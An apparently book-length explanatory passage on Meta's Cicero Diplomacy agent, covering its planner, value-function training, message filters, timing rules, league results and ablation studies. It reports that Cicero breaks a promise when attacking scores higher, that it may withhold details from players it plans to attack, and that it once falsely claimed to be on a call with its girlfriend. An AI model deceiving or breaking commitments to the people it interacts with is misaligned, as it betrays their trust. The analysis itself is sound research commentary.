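P is the fast policy from self-play, which can estimate the probability of a whole combination of actions or of a single player's action. The numerator is the probability that the players choose these actions together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they chose independently. The weight is above 1 for combinations that occur more often than they would by chance.

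Suppose, using invented numbers, that P gives 45% to each of the two combinations in which the support matches and 5% to each of the other two. Independent choices would give 25% to each. The matching combinations therefore get a weight of 1.8 and the others 0.2, and the chance of a coordinated attack rises from 50% to 90%.

The fast policy does not use dialogue, so this step cannot reveal what France and Germany agreed. It only adds the general tendency of players in such positions to coordinate. If the two have quarrelled in private and the board shows no sign of it, the planner will still predict that they will work together.

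### Choosing Cicero's own action

With a joint forecast of the other six players, π₋ᵢ, the planner chooses the action a that maximises

u(a, π₋ᵢ) + 0.003 · log τ(a).

The first term is Cicero's expected score. The second penalizes actions that have low probability under the anchor policy, which takes account of Cicero's own conversations. The planner outputs a single action rather than a probability distribution, so the dialogue model has one plan to write from.

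The toy example works differently when Cicero made the promise and is deciding whether to keep it. With the same probabilities and values as before, keeping it scores 0.14 + 0.003 · ln 0.8, or 0.139, and attacking scores 0.17 + 0.003 · ln 0.2, or 0.165, so Cicero attacks. The anchor assigns keeping the promise four times the probability of attacking, but that adds only 0.003 · ln 4, or about 0.004 of a game's score, while attacking gains 0.03. To change the decision, the anchor would have to make keeping the promise about 22,000 times as likely as attacking.

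If two actions differ by less than that 0.004, Cicero takes the one that better fits the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately used different values of λ for prediction and choice. The larger values let the dialogue inform Cicero's predictions about other players, while the smaller one lets Cicero depart from what a person would probably do in its place when that move is poor. The smaller value, 0.003, is still thirty times the one Diplodocus normally used for its own moves.

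The same rule deals with the false thanks from Russia. Suppose that after the message the anchor gives 85% to Belgium and 10% to Norway. Belgium's advantage is then 0.003 · ln 8.5, or about 0.006, and Cicero will still go to Norway if that move is worth over 0.006 of a game's score more than Belgium. Brown and colleagues write that planning "eliminates this weakness". That is true of serious blunders, provided the value function rates them as serious. A false message can still decide between moves of nearly equal value, though the choice then makes little difference to the score.

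Bakhtin and colleagues show the whole process in a position where Cicero, as France, is fighting England and has just proposed that they stop. They compare three possible replies:

- England agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero puts 85% on an English withdrawal, pulls back its fleet as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.
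- England refuses, because it does not trust France. Cicero now puts about 90% on an English attack, keeps its armies on the coast and uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh.
- England agrees to leave the Channel if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero rejects both army moves, because they would make it too vulnerable. It still pulls its fleet back to the North Atlantic, but keeps the armies where they can defend the coast.

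England offers to leave the Channel in both the first and last replies, but asks for something different in return each time. An imitation model might well have accepted both offers, because people who negotiate in such detail often reach an agreement. The planner accepts the first offer and rejects the last, whose terms would expose Cicero's coast.

### Learning what a position is worth

All these calculations depend on the value function. If it overrates a position, piKL will predict that sensible players try to reach it, and Cicero may try to reach it too. Human games provided limited data for training this function, because the team had only about 100,000 final results, and a single result is weak evidence of how good a position was in the middle of the game. A player may be winning in 1904 and still lose because of an unrelated mistake in 1907.

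Self-play can supply far more positions. But realistic self-play would require the simulated players to negotiate before every move, and generating all those conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The team found a way to leave out the conversations while keeping some of their effects.

In the human games, players' orders reflect what they negotiated. When two players agree on a supported attack, one orders the move and the other orders the matching support. A model that predicts each player separately misses this connection, so the team trained a model on the joint actions of several players, using only the board and the recent orders as input. It learned which actions tend to occur together, including those that players had arranged in private messages. This model served as a joint anchor policy, shared by all seven players.

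The corresponding version of piKL changes the probability of a whole combination of actions, a = (a₁, …, a₇):

p(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Σᵢ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ).

The sum favours combinations in which the players' individual actions have high values. The joint anchor τ favours combinations that people would play, so a move and its matching support remain likely together. With separate anchors, each player's orders might still be plausible, but they would be chosen independently of the other players' orders.

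Even with only 35 actions per player, there are more than 60 billion combinations, far too many to evaluate on every turn of every training game. The team used an approximation that takes one small step towards the improved policy at a time and estimates the result from samples. The training then ran as a loop:

1. Programs play games against each other. On each turn they compute an improved joint policy, with λ fixed at 0.03, and sample everyone's actions from it.
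2. The training adjusts the value function so that its estimate for a position matches the average estimate for the positions one turn later.
3. It also adjusts the policy network towards the improved policy, and the updated networks go back to the programs playing the games.

The anchor policy stayed the same throughout, which provided the human constraint that DORA lacked. The resulting value function estimates a player's final score, assuming everyone keeps playing roughly as people do, but with fewer mistakes and the usual amount of private coordination.

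### Does modelling coordination help?

Brown and colleagues tested the policy and the value function separately. For the policy, they let one model control six players against a single program that used search. The six players together took 47% of the points when the model predicted their actions separately and 52% when it predicted them jointly. Both versions had learned from human games without any self-play, so the joint model had evidently learned some useful coordination from the orders alone.

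The researchers then tested four versions of the same kind of agent, each with a different value function. In one test, each version faced six imitation agents that coordinated their moves. In the other, it played among search programs that each chose their moves independently. An even share among the seven players would be about 14% in either test.

| How the value function was trained | Score against coordinating agents | Score among independent agents |
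|---|---|---|
| Imitation, each player predicted separately | 45% | 17% |
| Imitation, players predicted jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play with separate anchors, as in Diplodocus | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play with a joint anchor (Cicero) | 55% | 22% |

The reported margins of error are about one point. Against coordinating agents, self-play with separate anchors was barely better than imitation, while the joint anchor added eight points. Among independent agents, the joint anchor lowered the score by four points. Both results make sense, because a function that values positions as if neighbours will combine against a player will misjudge positions in which they never do. People combine in full-press Diplomacy, so Cicero's designers had good reason to accept the loss.

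The size of the gain against human opponents is harder to judge. Brown and colleagues used programs because repeated tests with people were impractical. The coordinating agents, like the anchor in Cicero's training, were models that imitated human play. The test therefore shows that the value function learned to handle this model of coordination, and its benefit against people depends on how well that model matches how people coordinate.

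### Only the current turn

Leaving dialogue out of the value function made training computationally feasible, but it also limits what Cicero can plan. During a turn, messages affect the anchor policies and therefore the forecasts of players' next moves. After the simulator carries out the orders, the value function uses only the board and recent orders to estimate how the rest of the game will go. It gives two positions the same value if their boards and recent orders match, even if Cicero has a loyal ally in one and has just insulted that player in the other.

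Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions. It did not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game. The value function's estimates can reflect that attacking a neighbour tends to lead to a long war, because such wars appear in the orders of human games. But the estimates are the same whether or not the attack broke a promise, and they do not rise when Cicero reassures an ally whose help it will need three years later.

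The planner had no way to calculate what the goodwill earned by Cicero's messages would be worth in later turns. Meta AI's announcement nevertheless described Cicero as able to deduce that it would need a particular player's support later in the game and then "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". Cicero did write about long-term alliances, and in one published example it discussed with Italy whether to go after Turkey or head west. The dialogue model could produce such messages because people write them.

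## From plan to sent message: choosing, filtering and timing

The planner produces one action for Cicero and, for each other player, a forecast covering many possible actions. An intent includes only one action for each side, so the system has to pick one for the recipient before the dialogue model can write a message. It then has to check whether the message is fit to send and whether now is a good time to send it.

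The Austrian attack on Bohemia is again the example. Brown and colleagues' diagram of the system shows the plan, Vienna to Bohemia with support from Tyrolia, alongside a message that greets Italy, proposes working together and suggests that both would grow quickly if Italy gave this support. The diagram omits the details between the plan and the message, so the numbers and rejected messages below for this example are invented.

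### Choosing what to ask for

Cicero's half of the intent is the action it currently plans to play. To choose Italy's half, the system uses two probability distributions. One is the planner's forecast of what Italy will do. The other comes from an "imitation intent model", which the team trained on the labelled human messages to predict which orders the next message in a conversation will be about. The system considers only Italian actions that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable action in each distribution. From these, it picks the one with the highest expected score for Cicero, assuming Cicero plays its planned action.

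Suppose the figures for Italy are as follows:

| Italy's action | Planner's forecast | Probability that people would discuss it | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrolia moves to Munich | 50% | 30% | 0.15 |
| Tyrolia holds | 27% | 28% | 0.15 |
| Tyrolia supports Vienna to Bohemia | 20% | 40% | 0.18 |
| Italy lets Austria take Venice | 3% | 2% | 0.21 |

Austria would gain most from taking Venice, but that action drops out because its 3% probability is less than a tenth of 50%. It would also have failed on the other distribution. Of the remaining three actions, the support benefits Austria most, so it goes into the intent. The message is worth sending because Italy is currently more likely to do something else.

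The forecast can also favour proposals that the recipient has not thought of, because piKL gives some probability to moves that would be good for Italy even if few people play them. The imitation intent model is used to keep the dialogue model close to its training data by excluding plans that nobody would bring up at this stage of the conversation. If no action qualifies, the system uses the imitation intent model's most probable action.

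This model also adds one action for Cicero and one for the recipient to the lists the planner searches, so the planner considers at least one action that fits the conversation. According to MetaAI_Official, this is how Cicero could take up an unexpected suggestion from another player, since the planner would evaluate the move and play it if it was good.

The imitation intent model, not the planner, chooses the intent's orders for later turns. It takes the current turn's orders as given and fills in the most likely continuation. The team considered this good enough because the future position is so uncertain, and it saved time. So when Austria discusses the following season with Italy, its message is based on a guess about what people would do next, not on a search that compared alternatives.

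### Sixteen classifiers against nonsense

The dialogue model now writes candidate messages. It draws each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%, so repeated attempts produce different texts. One candidate might correctly ask for support from Tyrolia, while another asks for support from Venice, which does not border Bohemia.

Brown and colleagues report that the unfiltered model often contradicted its earlier conversations, referred to moves that had never happened or discussed impossible plans. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game. A nonsensical message could lose Cicero an ally and lead to more nonsense, since the model imitates its previous messages.

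To catch such errors, the team trained 16 classifiers to distinguish real human messages from faulty ones. This required a large supply of faulty messages, which the team produced in several ways:

- A program replaced the names of powers or places, turning a move to Paris into a move to Picardy, for example.
- It deleted one to three messages from the preceding conversation, so that a sensible reply became a non sequitur.
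- A language model filled in the gaps after a program had hidden half the words of a human message. The model could not see the board or the conversation, so it tended to insert plausible but wrong details.
- Another weak model, which could read only a short stretch of conversation, wrote whole messages or completed explanations that began with phrases such as "I moved to the English Channel because".

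The team trained half the classifiers mainly with the gap-filling method. It trained two more with versions of that method that focused on numbers and on negations such as "can't", because the dialogue model often got these wrong.

Each classifier gives a probability that the message is nonsense, and the system rejects the message if any probability exceeds that classifier's threshold. To set the thresholds, the team used 1,448 messages from development games, of which experts had labelled 348 as nonsense. The final thresholds caught 90% of the nonsense in this set and 83% of the nonsense in another 362 messages that the team had kept for evaluation.

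The settings also rejected 63% of all the messages in the tuning set, including about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. That is nearly two sensible messages rejected for every nonsensical one. Nonsense fell from 24% of messages to about 6% of those that passed. The team could accept losing good messages because the model could write another, and the team expected this to take 2.7 attempts on average to get one through. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53% of messages.

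Strict filtering might have left Cicero with bland messages, because "ok" is less likely to contain a mistake than a detailed joint plan. The team checked how the final settings affected message length. The median fell by 7.3% overall, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. When the team tested the classifiers separately, some of them did favour short or vague messages, as did a simpler method that rejected any message containing an improbable word.

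### Checking the message against the plan

A candidate message can make sense and still contradict the plan it was supposed to express. For example, a message to Italy might say that the army in Vienna will stay where it is. The board position allows this, but the plan is to move that army to Bohemia.

The intent-correspondence check uses a model that predicts orders from conversations. It calculates the probability of Cicero's planned action, a, given the dialogue so far, D, and then again as if Cicero had also sent the candidate message m. The system rejects the message if

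P(a | D, m) − P(a | D) < −0.005.

If the message about staying in Vienna lowers the probability of the attack from 60% to 30%, it fails the check by a wide margin. But the check rejects a message even for a drop of just over half a percentage point, so it also removes many messages that don't contradict anything.

The team calibrated the check on 1,013 messages from five games between people and an early version of the agent. Only 20 contradicted their intents. The check caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected about 240 of the others (24%). The 65% is rough, since two more or fewer catches would have changed it by ten points. It may also be too high, because the team chose the threshold using the same messages.

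A Diplomacy expert examined the check's effect in five self-play games. Most of the rejected messages did not clearly contradict the plan, but the expert considered many of them poor or "generic waffle" and thought the dialogue was better without them. In the league games, the check rejected 19% of messages. MetaAI_Official said the check was meant to remove "the most egregious cases" of a mismatch between Cicero's messages and its planned action.

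The check covers only what a message says about Cicero's own orders for the current turn, not the recipient's orders or later turns. It also cannot prevent a mismatch if the planner chooses different orders after the message is sent.

### Messages that give too much away

A message that fits the plan can still undermine it. Suppose Austria is also talking to Germany, whose army is in Bohemia. If Austria accurately announced the attack, Germany could support Bohemia from Munich, which would make the forces equal and stop the Austrian army.

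Alexander Holden Miller, an engineering manager on the Cicero team, gives a similar example in SuperDataScience's podcast interview *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023). Cicero has a unit next to two of an opponent's supply centres, and the opponent has one unit to defend them. The opponent normally has an even chance of guessing which one Cicero will attack, but if Cicero reveals its target, the opponent can block the attack with certainty.

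Cicero's value filter estimates the cost of such a disclosure. It adds each candidate message to the conversation, recomputes the anchor policy and runs the piKL search with the recipient again. This produces a new forecast, π(b | D, m), of the recipient's action b. Leaving out the other players, the value of the message is

V(m) = Σ_b π(b | D, m) · u(a, b),

where u(a, b) is Cicero's expected score if it plays its planned action a and the recipient plays b.

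In the conversation with Italy, suppose Austria's score is 0.18 if it gets the support and 0.15 if it does not. A clear request that raises the chance of support to 60% has a value of 0.168. A vague greeting that leaves the chance at 20% has a value of 0.156.

The system scores eight candidate messages. If the best and worst scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it discards the bottom three messages and chooses at random from the other five. The request and the greeting differ by 0.012, so the filter would apply here. The team set the thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time, because small differences in score might reflect errors in the estimates more than real differences between messages.

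Rerunning the search also prevents the filter from overrating messages that ask for too much, such as one thanking Italy for agreeing to give up Venice when it never agreed. This works because the new forecast accounts for what Italy would lose.

The filter had a modest benefit. Diplomacy experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 situations, and when they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time. The team used the filter only to remove the worst candidates. Miller says the team could not get it to work well enough to pick the best one.

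When Cicero plans to attack the recipient, the value filter and the intent-correspondence check can reject different messages. If Austria tells Germany that it will leave Bohemia alone, the message makes the attack less likely under the order-prediction model, so the intent-correspondence check should reject it. If Austria announces the attack, the value filter may reject the message. A message about something else has the best chance of passing both. MetaAI_Official acknowledged that Cicero might strategically withhold details from a player it was going to attack, which may or may not count as deception.

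### Word lists and simple rules

The remaining filters are mostly lists and rules written by hand. An ordinary abusive-language detector would have been little help, because "Let's attack France" and "Why did you stab me?" are normal things to write in Diplomacy. The team started with a public list of offensive words and added insults from the human games. It found more by giving the dialogue model an aggressive message followed by an opening such as "He's such a..." and seeing how the model completed it.

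The model also tended to make up details about its personal life, earlier games or problems with the website, because people often mention these in the training data. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases related to these topics, including "timezone" and "previous game". Other rules rejected exact repetitions within a turn, web addresses, common names and imitations of the website's automatic notices.

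These lists and rules rejected about 15% of a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages from positions in the first 15 league games. Most of the rejected messages, 133 of them, were too short. The system refused any message under 20 characters if it would open the turn's conversation with a player or follow another short message, because dull messages tended to lead to more dull messages. The lists of offensive and rude language removed four messages.

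Filtering could also leave Cicero with nothing to send. Miller recalls a game in which a player asked why Cicero had gone quiet, and Cicero replied that it had been on a call with its girlfriend. He suggests that the player's messages may have come too fast for Cicero to answer, or that the filters had rejected every reply. If the filters caused the silence, they indirectly led to the kind of false statement they were designed to stop. The word list also failed to catch the girlfriend claim.

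### When to speak

A player who rarely writes gains few allies. But if Cicero wrote too often, its conversations would no longer resemble the training data, its messages could become incoherent, and the unusual frequency might reveal that it was a machine.

The team trained a scheduler to predict how long a person would wait before writing to a particular player, or whether the person would write again that turn. Much of its training data gave only a minimum waiting time. If Austria wrote to Italy after 40 seconds, for example, the record showed that Austria had gone at least 40 seconds without writing to Germany, but not how long it would have waited to do so without the message to Italy.

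The predicted times were unusable. The game records did not include when each turn began and ended, so the scheduler often proposed sending messages just before the deadline or after it. The team kept only the scheduler's prediction of whether to write. Cicero sent each message after 15 seconds, or once it had planned and written the message if that took longer. For replies, the team had Cicero answer unless the scheduler gave at least a 75% chance that a person would write no more. With this threshold, the scheduler's decisions matched those of human judges in 92% of 59 test cases.

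Imitating the average person would also have made Cicero too quiet. The top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. In addition, the scheduler had no access to the intent, so it could not take into account that Cicero's plan depended on another player's help. The team added two rules to make Cicero start more conversations:

- In the first two game years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn.
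- On any turn, it tried to write to a player if its initial intent had either of them supporting or convoying the other's units, or both attacking the same opponent.

Austria's plan for Bohemia would trigger the second rule because it needs Italy's support. After the first two years, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns but accounted for less than about 16% of the messages. Cicero would probably have written many of the other messages anyway.

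### A machine for each conversation

The league gave players five minutes to negotiate each turn. The team had aimed for games with 24-hour turns, but these can last months, so it could not have collected enough of them. The shorter format probably helped hide mistakes, since opponents had less time to question Cicero about them. It also meant Cicero had to hold up to six conversations at once while taking 10 to 30 seconds to produce each message.

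The team used seven computers, one for each of the six recipients and one to keep Cicero's orders up to date. Brown and colleagues describe a machine with 80 processor cores and eight graphics processors. If all seven matched that description, Cicero used 56 graphics processors to play as one player in one game.

In the original design, any incoming message made Cicero restart its planning and writing. With several people writing at once, it might never have finished a message. The team therefore allowed only messages from the recipient to interrupt a conversation. They also relaxed the general rule of replanning after every message, letting Cicero reuse an intent for several messages in a row if nobody had written in the meantime.

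The drawback was that messages could be slightly out of date. Suppose Germany promises Austria that it will leave Bohemia while another machine is writing the request to Italy. The request may still go out, even though Austria no longer needs the support. The system that updates the orders can account for Germany's promise, but it cannot recall the message.

Cicero used about 22 neural networks to play a game, according to the team's list of models. One wrote the messages, and 16 only checked them for nonsense. A commenter on the forum post *Meta AI announces Cicero* called the additional components "dongles" and expected someone to replace them with a more general model within a year or two.

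The team never measured how much the filters helped Cicero against people. In simulated games against six agents that imitated human play, removing the nonsense filters slightly raised its score, from 32.0% to 35.8%. Brown and colleagues attribute this to more messages getting through. The imitation agents cooperated more when they received more messages, largely regardless of what the messages said, so they were a poor substitute for people, who might lose trust in an incoherent ally.

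### The Venice contradiction

Meta AI (2022) published an exchange in which a message that contradicted an earlier one got past the filters. Cicero was playing Austria in a test game, and one of the researchers was playing Italy. Cicero asked whether Italy could move its units from Venice to Piedmont and from Apulia to Venice, and Italy replied that this was the plan. Later, Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy was going to hold there. Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested the move, but agreed to hold in Venice and offered support into the Aegean Sea. Cicero replied that all was well and accepted the support, without explaining the contradiction.

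The published exchange does not include the plans behind the messages, but Cicero may have replanned, with Venice holding in the new plan. In that case the later message matched its current intent. The intent-correspondence check was unlikely to reject the message, because it tests Cicero's own orders and the contradiction concerned Italy's. The value filter compares messages by their expected effect on the current turn and ignores the trust that Cicero might lose through a sudden reversal. Only the nonsense classifiers were left to catch the contradiction, and they missed it, although most of them took the earlier conversation as input.

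A person who had changed plans might have said so. Cicero's intent could specify that Venice should now hold, but not that Cicero had recommended something else a few messages earlier. The dialogue model had to infer the change from the conversation alone and write the explanation itself.

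## What the games showed, and how much the talking mattered

Cicero did well against people despite mistakes like the one over Venice. It played 40 league games on webDiplomacy.net from 19 August to 13 October 2022, with five-minute turns that let players finish a game within two hours. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents.

These two figures are one result, since the other six players in a game shared the remaining 74.2%, an average of 12.4% each. The even share of 14.3% is a fairer baseline, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. Scores vary a lot from game to game. If Cicero's varied as much as those of Diplodocus in the no-press tournament, the standard error over 40 games would be about 4.5 percentage points. Cicero was therefore very probably better than its average opponent, but its true advantage could be considerably larger or smaller than the one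 measured in the league.

### The rankings

Brown and colleagues list the average score of everyone who played in a game with Cicero. Cicero's place depends on how many games a player needs in order to count:

| Players compared | Cicero's place | Who finished above it |
|---|---|---|
| All 83 | 10th | Nine people, six of whom played only once |
| The 46 with more than one game | 4th | Three people, with 11, 4 and 2 games |
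| The 19 with at least five games | 2nd | One person, who averaged 35.1% over 11 games |

Tenth of 83 is just outside the top 10%, so the team's headline claim covers only people who played more than once. Leaving out the others is reasonable, because one game is a poor measure of skill. Of the 37 people who played one game, six beat Cicero's average and 13 scored nothing. Even 11 games leave a lot of room for luck, with a standard error of eight or nine points by the same estimate as before. The league results therefore cannot show whether the person at the top of the last group was really better than Cicero.

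The list slightly favours Cicero because it covers only games in which Cicero took part. Every person on it always played against Cicero, while Cicero played only against people, so a person as strong as Cicero would have faced slightly harder games.

The league also included an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, which Cicero won. Participants could play up to six games, and their rank depended on the average of their best three. This rule favored people who played more often, since someone with six games could drop the three worst. Only six participants played at least five games, so the other 15 could drop one result at most.

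### What "human-level" means in this league

The 18 opponents who played at least five games averaged 14.4% per game, and the other 64 averaged 10.0%, so Cicero took some of its points from occasional players, who did worse than the regulars. The regulars' scores ranged from 2.7% to 35.1%, and half were below 12%. Beating the average of this field is a modest achievement for a strong player. Cicero also outscored 17 of the 18 regulars, which is better evidence of skill but doesn't show how it would do against the best players in the world.

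The team kept Cicero's identity secret partly to make the test fair. After the team's earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. In the league, players could not see each other's usernames, and no message during a game suggested that anyone thought they were playing a machine. In the chat after one game, a player said they suspected one of Cicero's accounts, but the other players did not follow up.

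Brown and colleagues suspect that Cicero's mistakes went unnoticed because turns were short and because people sometimes make similar mistakes. They expect formats with longer negotiation periods to be harder, since players usually discuss their plans in more detail.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has played a lot of online Diplomacy, argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* that the format suited Cicero in several other ways. Five-minute turns gave people very little time to think and write to six other players, while Cicero could answer all six in detail. The fixed end in 1908 hurts people who keep playing as if the game will go on. Because the games were anonymous and one-off, Cicero could also let an attack pass without retaliating. Its opponents did not know this and still had to allow for revenge, so Cicero benefited from their fear without using units to retaliate. Mowshowitz did not expect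 it to do well at a world championship with full-length turns.

The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* adds that opponents who did not know they were facing Cicero probably could not learn its habits and exploit them. This limits what the league result shows, because strong human players normally have reputations that opponents can use against them.

Mowshowitz's assessment relies heavily on a video of one game between a person and six bots. Later evidence suggests that Cicero depended less on secrecy than he thought. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) told players in advance that they would face a machine and gave them ten minutes a turn. Cicero, which played every seat not taken by a person, still won most of the games. But ten minutes is short, and no one has tested whether Cicero could keep up a conversation that lasts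 a whole day.

### Supports that found their move

A strong planner might win despite poor diplomacy, so a high score does not show that Cicero conversed well. Meta (2022) claimed that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". The best available check on this claim is how often Cicero and other players coordinated their orders.

Brown and colleagues counted supports between different players in the 40 league games. They call a support coordinated if the other player made the move it supported. In the Bohemian example, Italy's support from Tyrolia is coordinated if Austria moves from Vienna to Bohemia. They also counted supports that changed the result of a turn, meaning the result would have been different if the supporting unit had held its place.

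For comparison, they took the orders Cicero had planned at the start of each turn, before anyone had written to anyone. They also computed the orders that Diplodocus, which ignores all dialogue, would have given in the same positions. They then checked how well these alternative orders fitted what the other players really did. The figures are averages per game:

| Orders | Supports given to others | Supports that changed the result | Coordinated supports |
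|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, as played | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's dialogue | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The last two columns include supports the player received as well as those it gave. Diplodocus would have offered the most support but coordinated the least, presumably because a player who cannot talk has to guess which move an ally will make. Over the whole league, Cicero's final orders produced 104 coordinated supports, compared with 83 for the orders it planned before the dialogue and 63 for Diplodocus.

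Talking during the turn therefore gained Cicero about one coordinated support every two games. That figure could understate the value of its dialogue. The earlier plans already reflected conversations from previous turns, and the count leaves out agreements that need no support, such as a promise to keep a border region empty. The other players might also have helped Cicero less, or attacked it, if it had never written to them.

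The count could also overstate the effect. When Cicero and Italy change their plans together during a turn, Italy's final orders will fit Cicero's new plan and not its old one. The old plan then looks badly coordinated, even if they would have worked together just as well had they kept to it.

Human players coordinated about 35% more supports than Cicero did, although both gave almost the same number. This does not fit well with Meta's claim. Some people may have preferred Cicero to a particular human neighbour, but on average people coordinated less with it than with each other. Cicero still finished with about twice their score, so much of its advantage must have come from something other than unusually close cooperation.

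### Removing parts of Cicero in simulation

The team switched off parts of Cicero only in simulated games. For each comparison, one test agent played 280 games against six identical opponents, 40 games as each of the seven powers. The opponents were either full copies of Cicero or "imitation agents", which chose both orders and intents by copying highly rated human players, without planning.

| Test agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
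|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero, sending no messages and ignoring all dialogue | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
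| Imitation agent, sending no messages | 1.1% | not tested |

The margins of error are two percentage points or less. Cicero scores 14.3% against its own copies because seven identical players split the score evenly. The 25.8% in the table matches its league score only by coincidence.

Against imitation agents, talking seems to matter as much as planning. An agent with neither scored 1.1%. Adding only dialogue raised the score to 14.3%, adding only the planner raised it to 13.7%, and Cicero, which has both, scored 32.0%. Dialogue therefore added more with the planner (18 points) than without it (13 points).

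However, Cicero's score against these opponents depended on the number of messages it sent and not their content, as the test without nonsense filters had already suggested. Removing the intents and all the filters raised its score by 3.5 points. The version that sent the most messages, which used the league's 15-second timing, scored 50.4%, and removing its intents and filters did not lower its score either.

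The researchers attribute this to a false inference like the one over Russia's thanks. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies. A model that only imitates them learns to read such messages as a sign of friendly moves, so it will cooperate with anyone who writes often enough.

Human players show this pattern too. Mowshowitz describes people in online games as writing at length to those they want as allies and becoming curt with those they are about to attack, so a player who keeps writing to everybody is a more attractive partner. Cicero probably gained something from this in the league too. But people may lose patience with nonsense, and the imitation agents did not, so the 18 points Cicero gained from dialogue against those agents are weak evidence of how much it would gain with people.

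Messages had much less effect on the copies of Cicero. A version that sent no messages and ignored everyone else's scored 10.5% against them, so removing dialogue altogether lowered the score by less than four points. Sending four times as many messages did not clearly raise it. Messages probably swayed the copies less because the planner checks what a sender stands to gain.

Removing the self-play value function lowered Cicero's score by about six points against either kind of opponent. Against other Ciceros, removing dialogue lowered it by less, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. An imitation agent scored only 4.5% against six Ciceros, even though it could talk. The benefit of dialogue thus depended heavily on the opponents, while the benefit of planning was fairly stable.

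Better messages did not help Cicero against imitation agents or its own copies. Without intents or filters, it did slightly better against the imitation agents and the same against its copies.

### Three talkers among seven copies

Wongkamjan and colleagues looked more closely at games between copies of Cicero. In each of 180 games, they chose three of the seven players at random and allowed them to communicate, while the other four played as in no-press Diplomacy. The games ended after 14 turns of movement, with ten minutes of communication before each. The researchers compared three kinds of communication, with 60 games for each:

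- The three players could send Cicero's ordinary messages.
- They could send only messages that a separate language-processing program was able to read as statements about game actions. The aim was to keep the tactical content and leave out the small talk.
- They sent random messages from old human games, matched to the sender's and recipient's powers and the year of the game. These looked like Diplomacy messages but had no real connection to the position.

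Wongkamjan and colleagues then used a linear regression to estimate how many supply centres each kind of communication added by the end of the game, after allowing for which power a player had. Messages about game actions did best, adding 0.2 centres more than random messages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Neither these nor ordinary messages were clearly better than random ones. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added an expected 2.8 centres, with an interval from 2.0 to 3.6. They take this as support for their view that Cicero wins through tactics.

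The result agrees with the Cicero team's own simulations, in which the quality of messages made no difference to other Ciceros. But the comparison is with random messages, not silence, so it does not measure the value of talking itself. The scope for cooperation was also limited, because three players form only three of the 21 possible pairs, and they might be as far apart as England and Turkey, which can do little for each other early in the game.

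The interval is also consistent with a moderate effect. Seven players share 34 centres, so the average is just under five, and a gain of 0.9 would be almost a fifth of that. France's advantage comes from the starting positions, and language could be worth much less than that and still decide a close game.

### Why people may reward talk more than copies do

Copies of Cicero need to communicate less with each other than people do. They all use the same anchor policy, value function and planning method, so each can predict from the board alone, quite well, what the others will do. A human ally may have an unusual plan or a poor grasp of the position, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. A message can also change a person's mind by pointing out a move they had missed, but another Cicero has probably evaluated that move already.

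People also react to being ignored. In the game that Mowshowitz discusses, a human playing Russia had agreed with the bot playing Austria to keep Galicia, the region between them, empty. The bot then didn't answer his messages for a turn. Its silence may not have meant anything, but he feared an attack, so he broke the agreement by moving into Galicia and started a war that he barely survived. A missed reply would probably do less damage among copies of Cicero, because they responded so little to how much others wrote.

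A player who never speaks, or who talks nonsense, might also look like a machine, and some of the people in the team's earlier experiments had wanted to attack the machine. For these reasons, self-play probably understates the benefits of talking to people and of talking sensibly, but we can't estimate by how much from self-play alone.

### Dividing the credit

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, came closer to separating the planner's effect from the dialogue model's in games with people. They turned Cicero into an adviser that suggested orders, messages or both to a player. In 12 games with 41 human players, they randomly chose which kind of advice, if any, each player got each turn. They then estimated how the advice affected the number of supply centres the player gained or lost that turn.

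Players who got move advice did slightly better, those who got both move and message advice did best, and those who got only message advice did worse. This would make sense if Cicero's messages are useful mainly alongside the orders they are meant to support, which is the assumption behind the design of the intents. But the effects were small. The coefficient for having no advice, for instance, was only about −0.05 centres per turn.

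The players also ignored most of the suggestions. Beginners accepted 33% of the move advice and 6% of the message advice, while experienced players accepted 6% and 3%. Players sometimes rejected a message and then wrote a similar one. When the adviser proposed "bounce in Galicia again?", one player asked the same question in his own words. The experiment therefore tests what people gain from seeing Cicero's ideas, which is not quite what Cicero gains from its own messages.

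The planner seems to explain more of Cicero's success than the dialogue does. Diplodocus scored 26% to 27% against people in no-press games, about the same as Cicero's league score. The opponents and conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this kind of planning can produce such a lead without language.

That lead would be hard to keep in a game where everyone else can negotiate. Among six imitation agents that talked to each other, Diplodocus scored 11.3%, less than an even share. A silent player cannot arrange a joint attack or talk a neighbour out of one. Cicero's dialogue model let it negotiate, and the support counts suggest that it did so with some success, though less than people had with each other.

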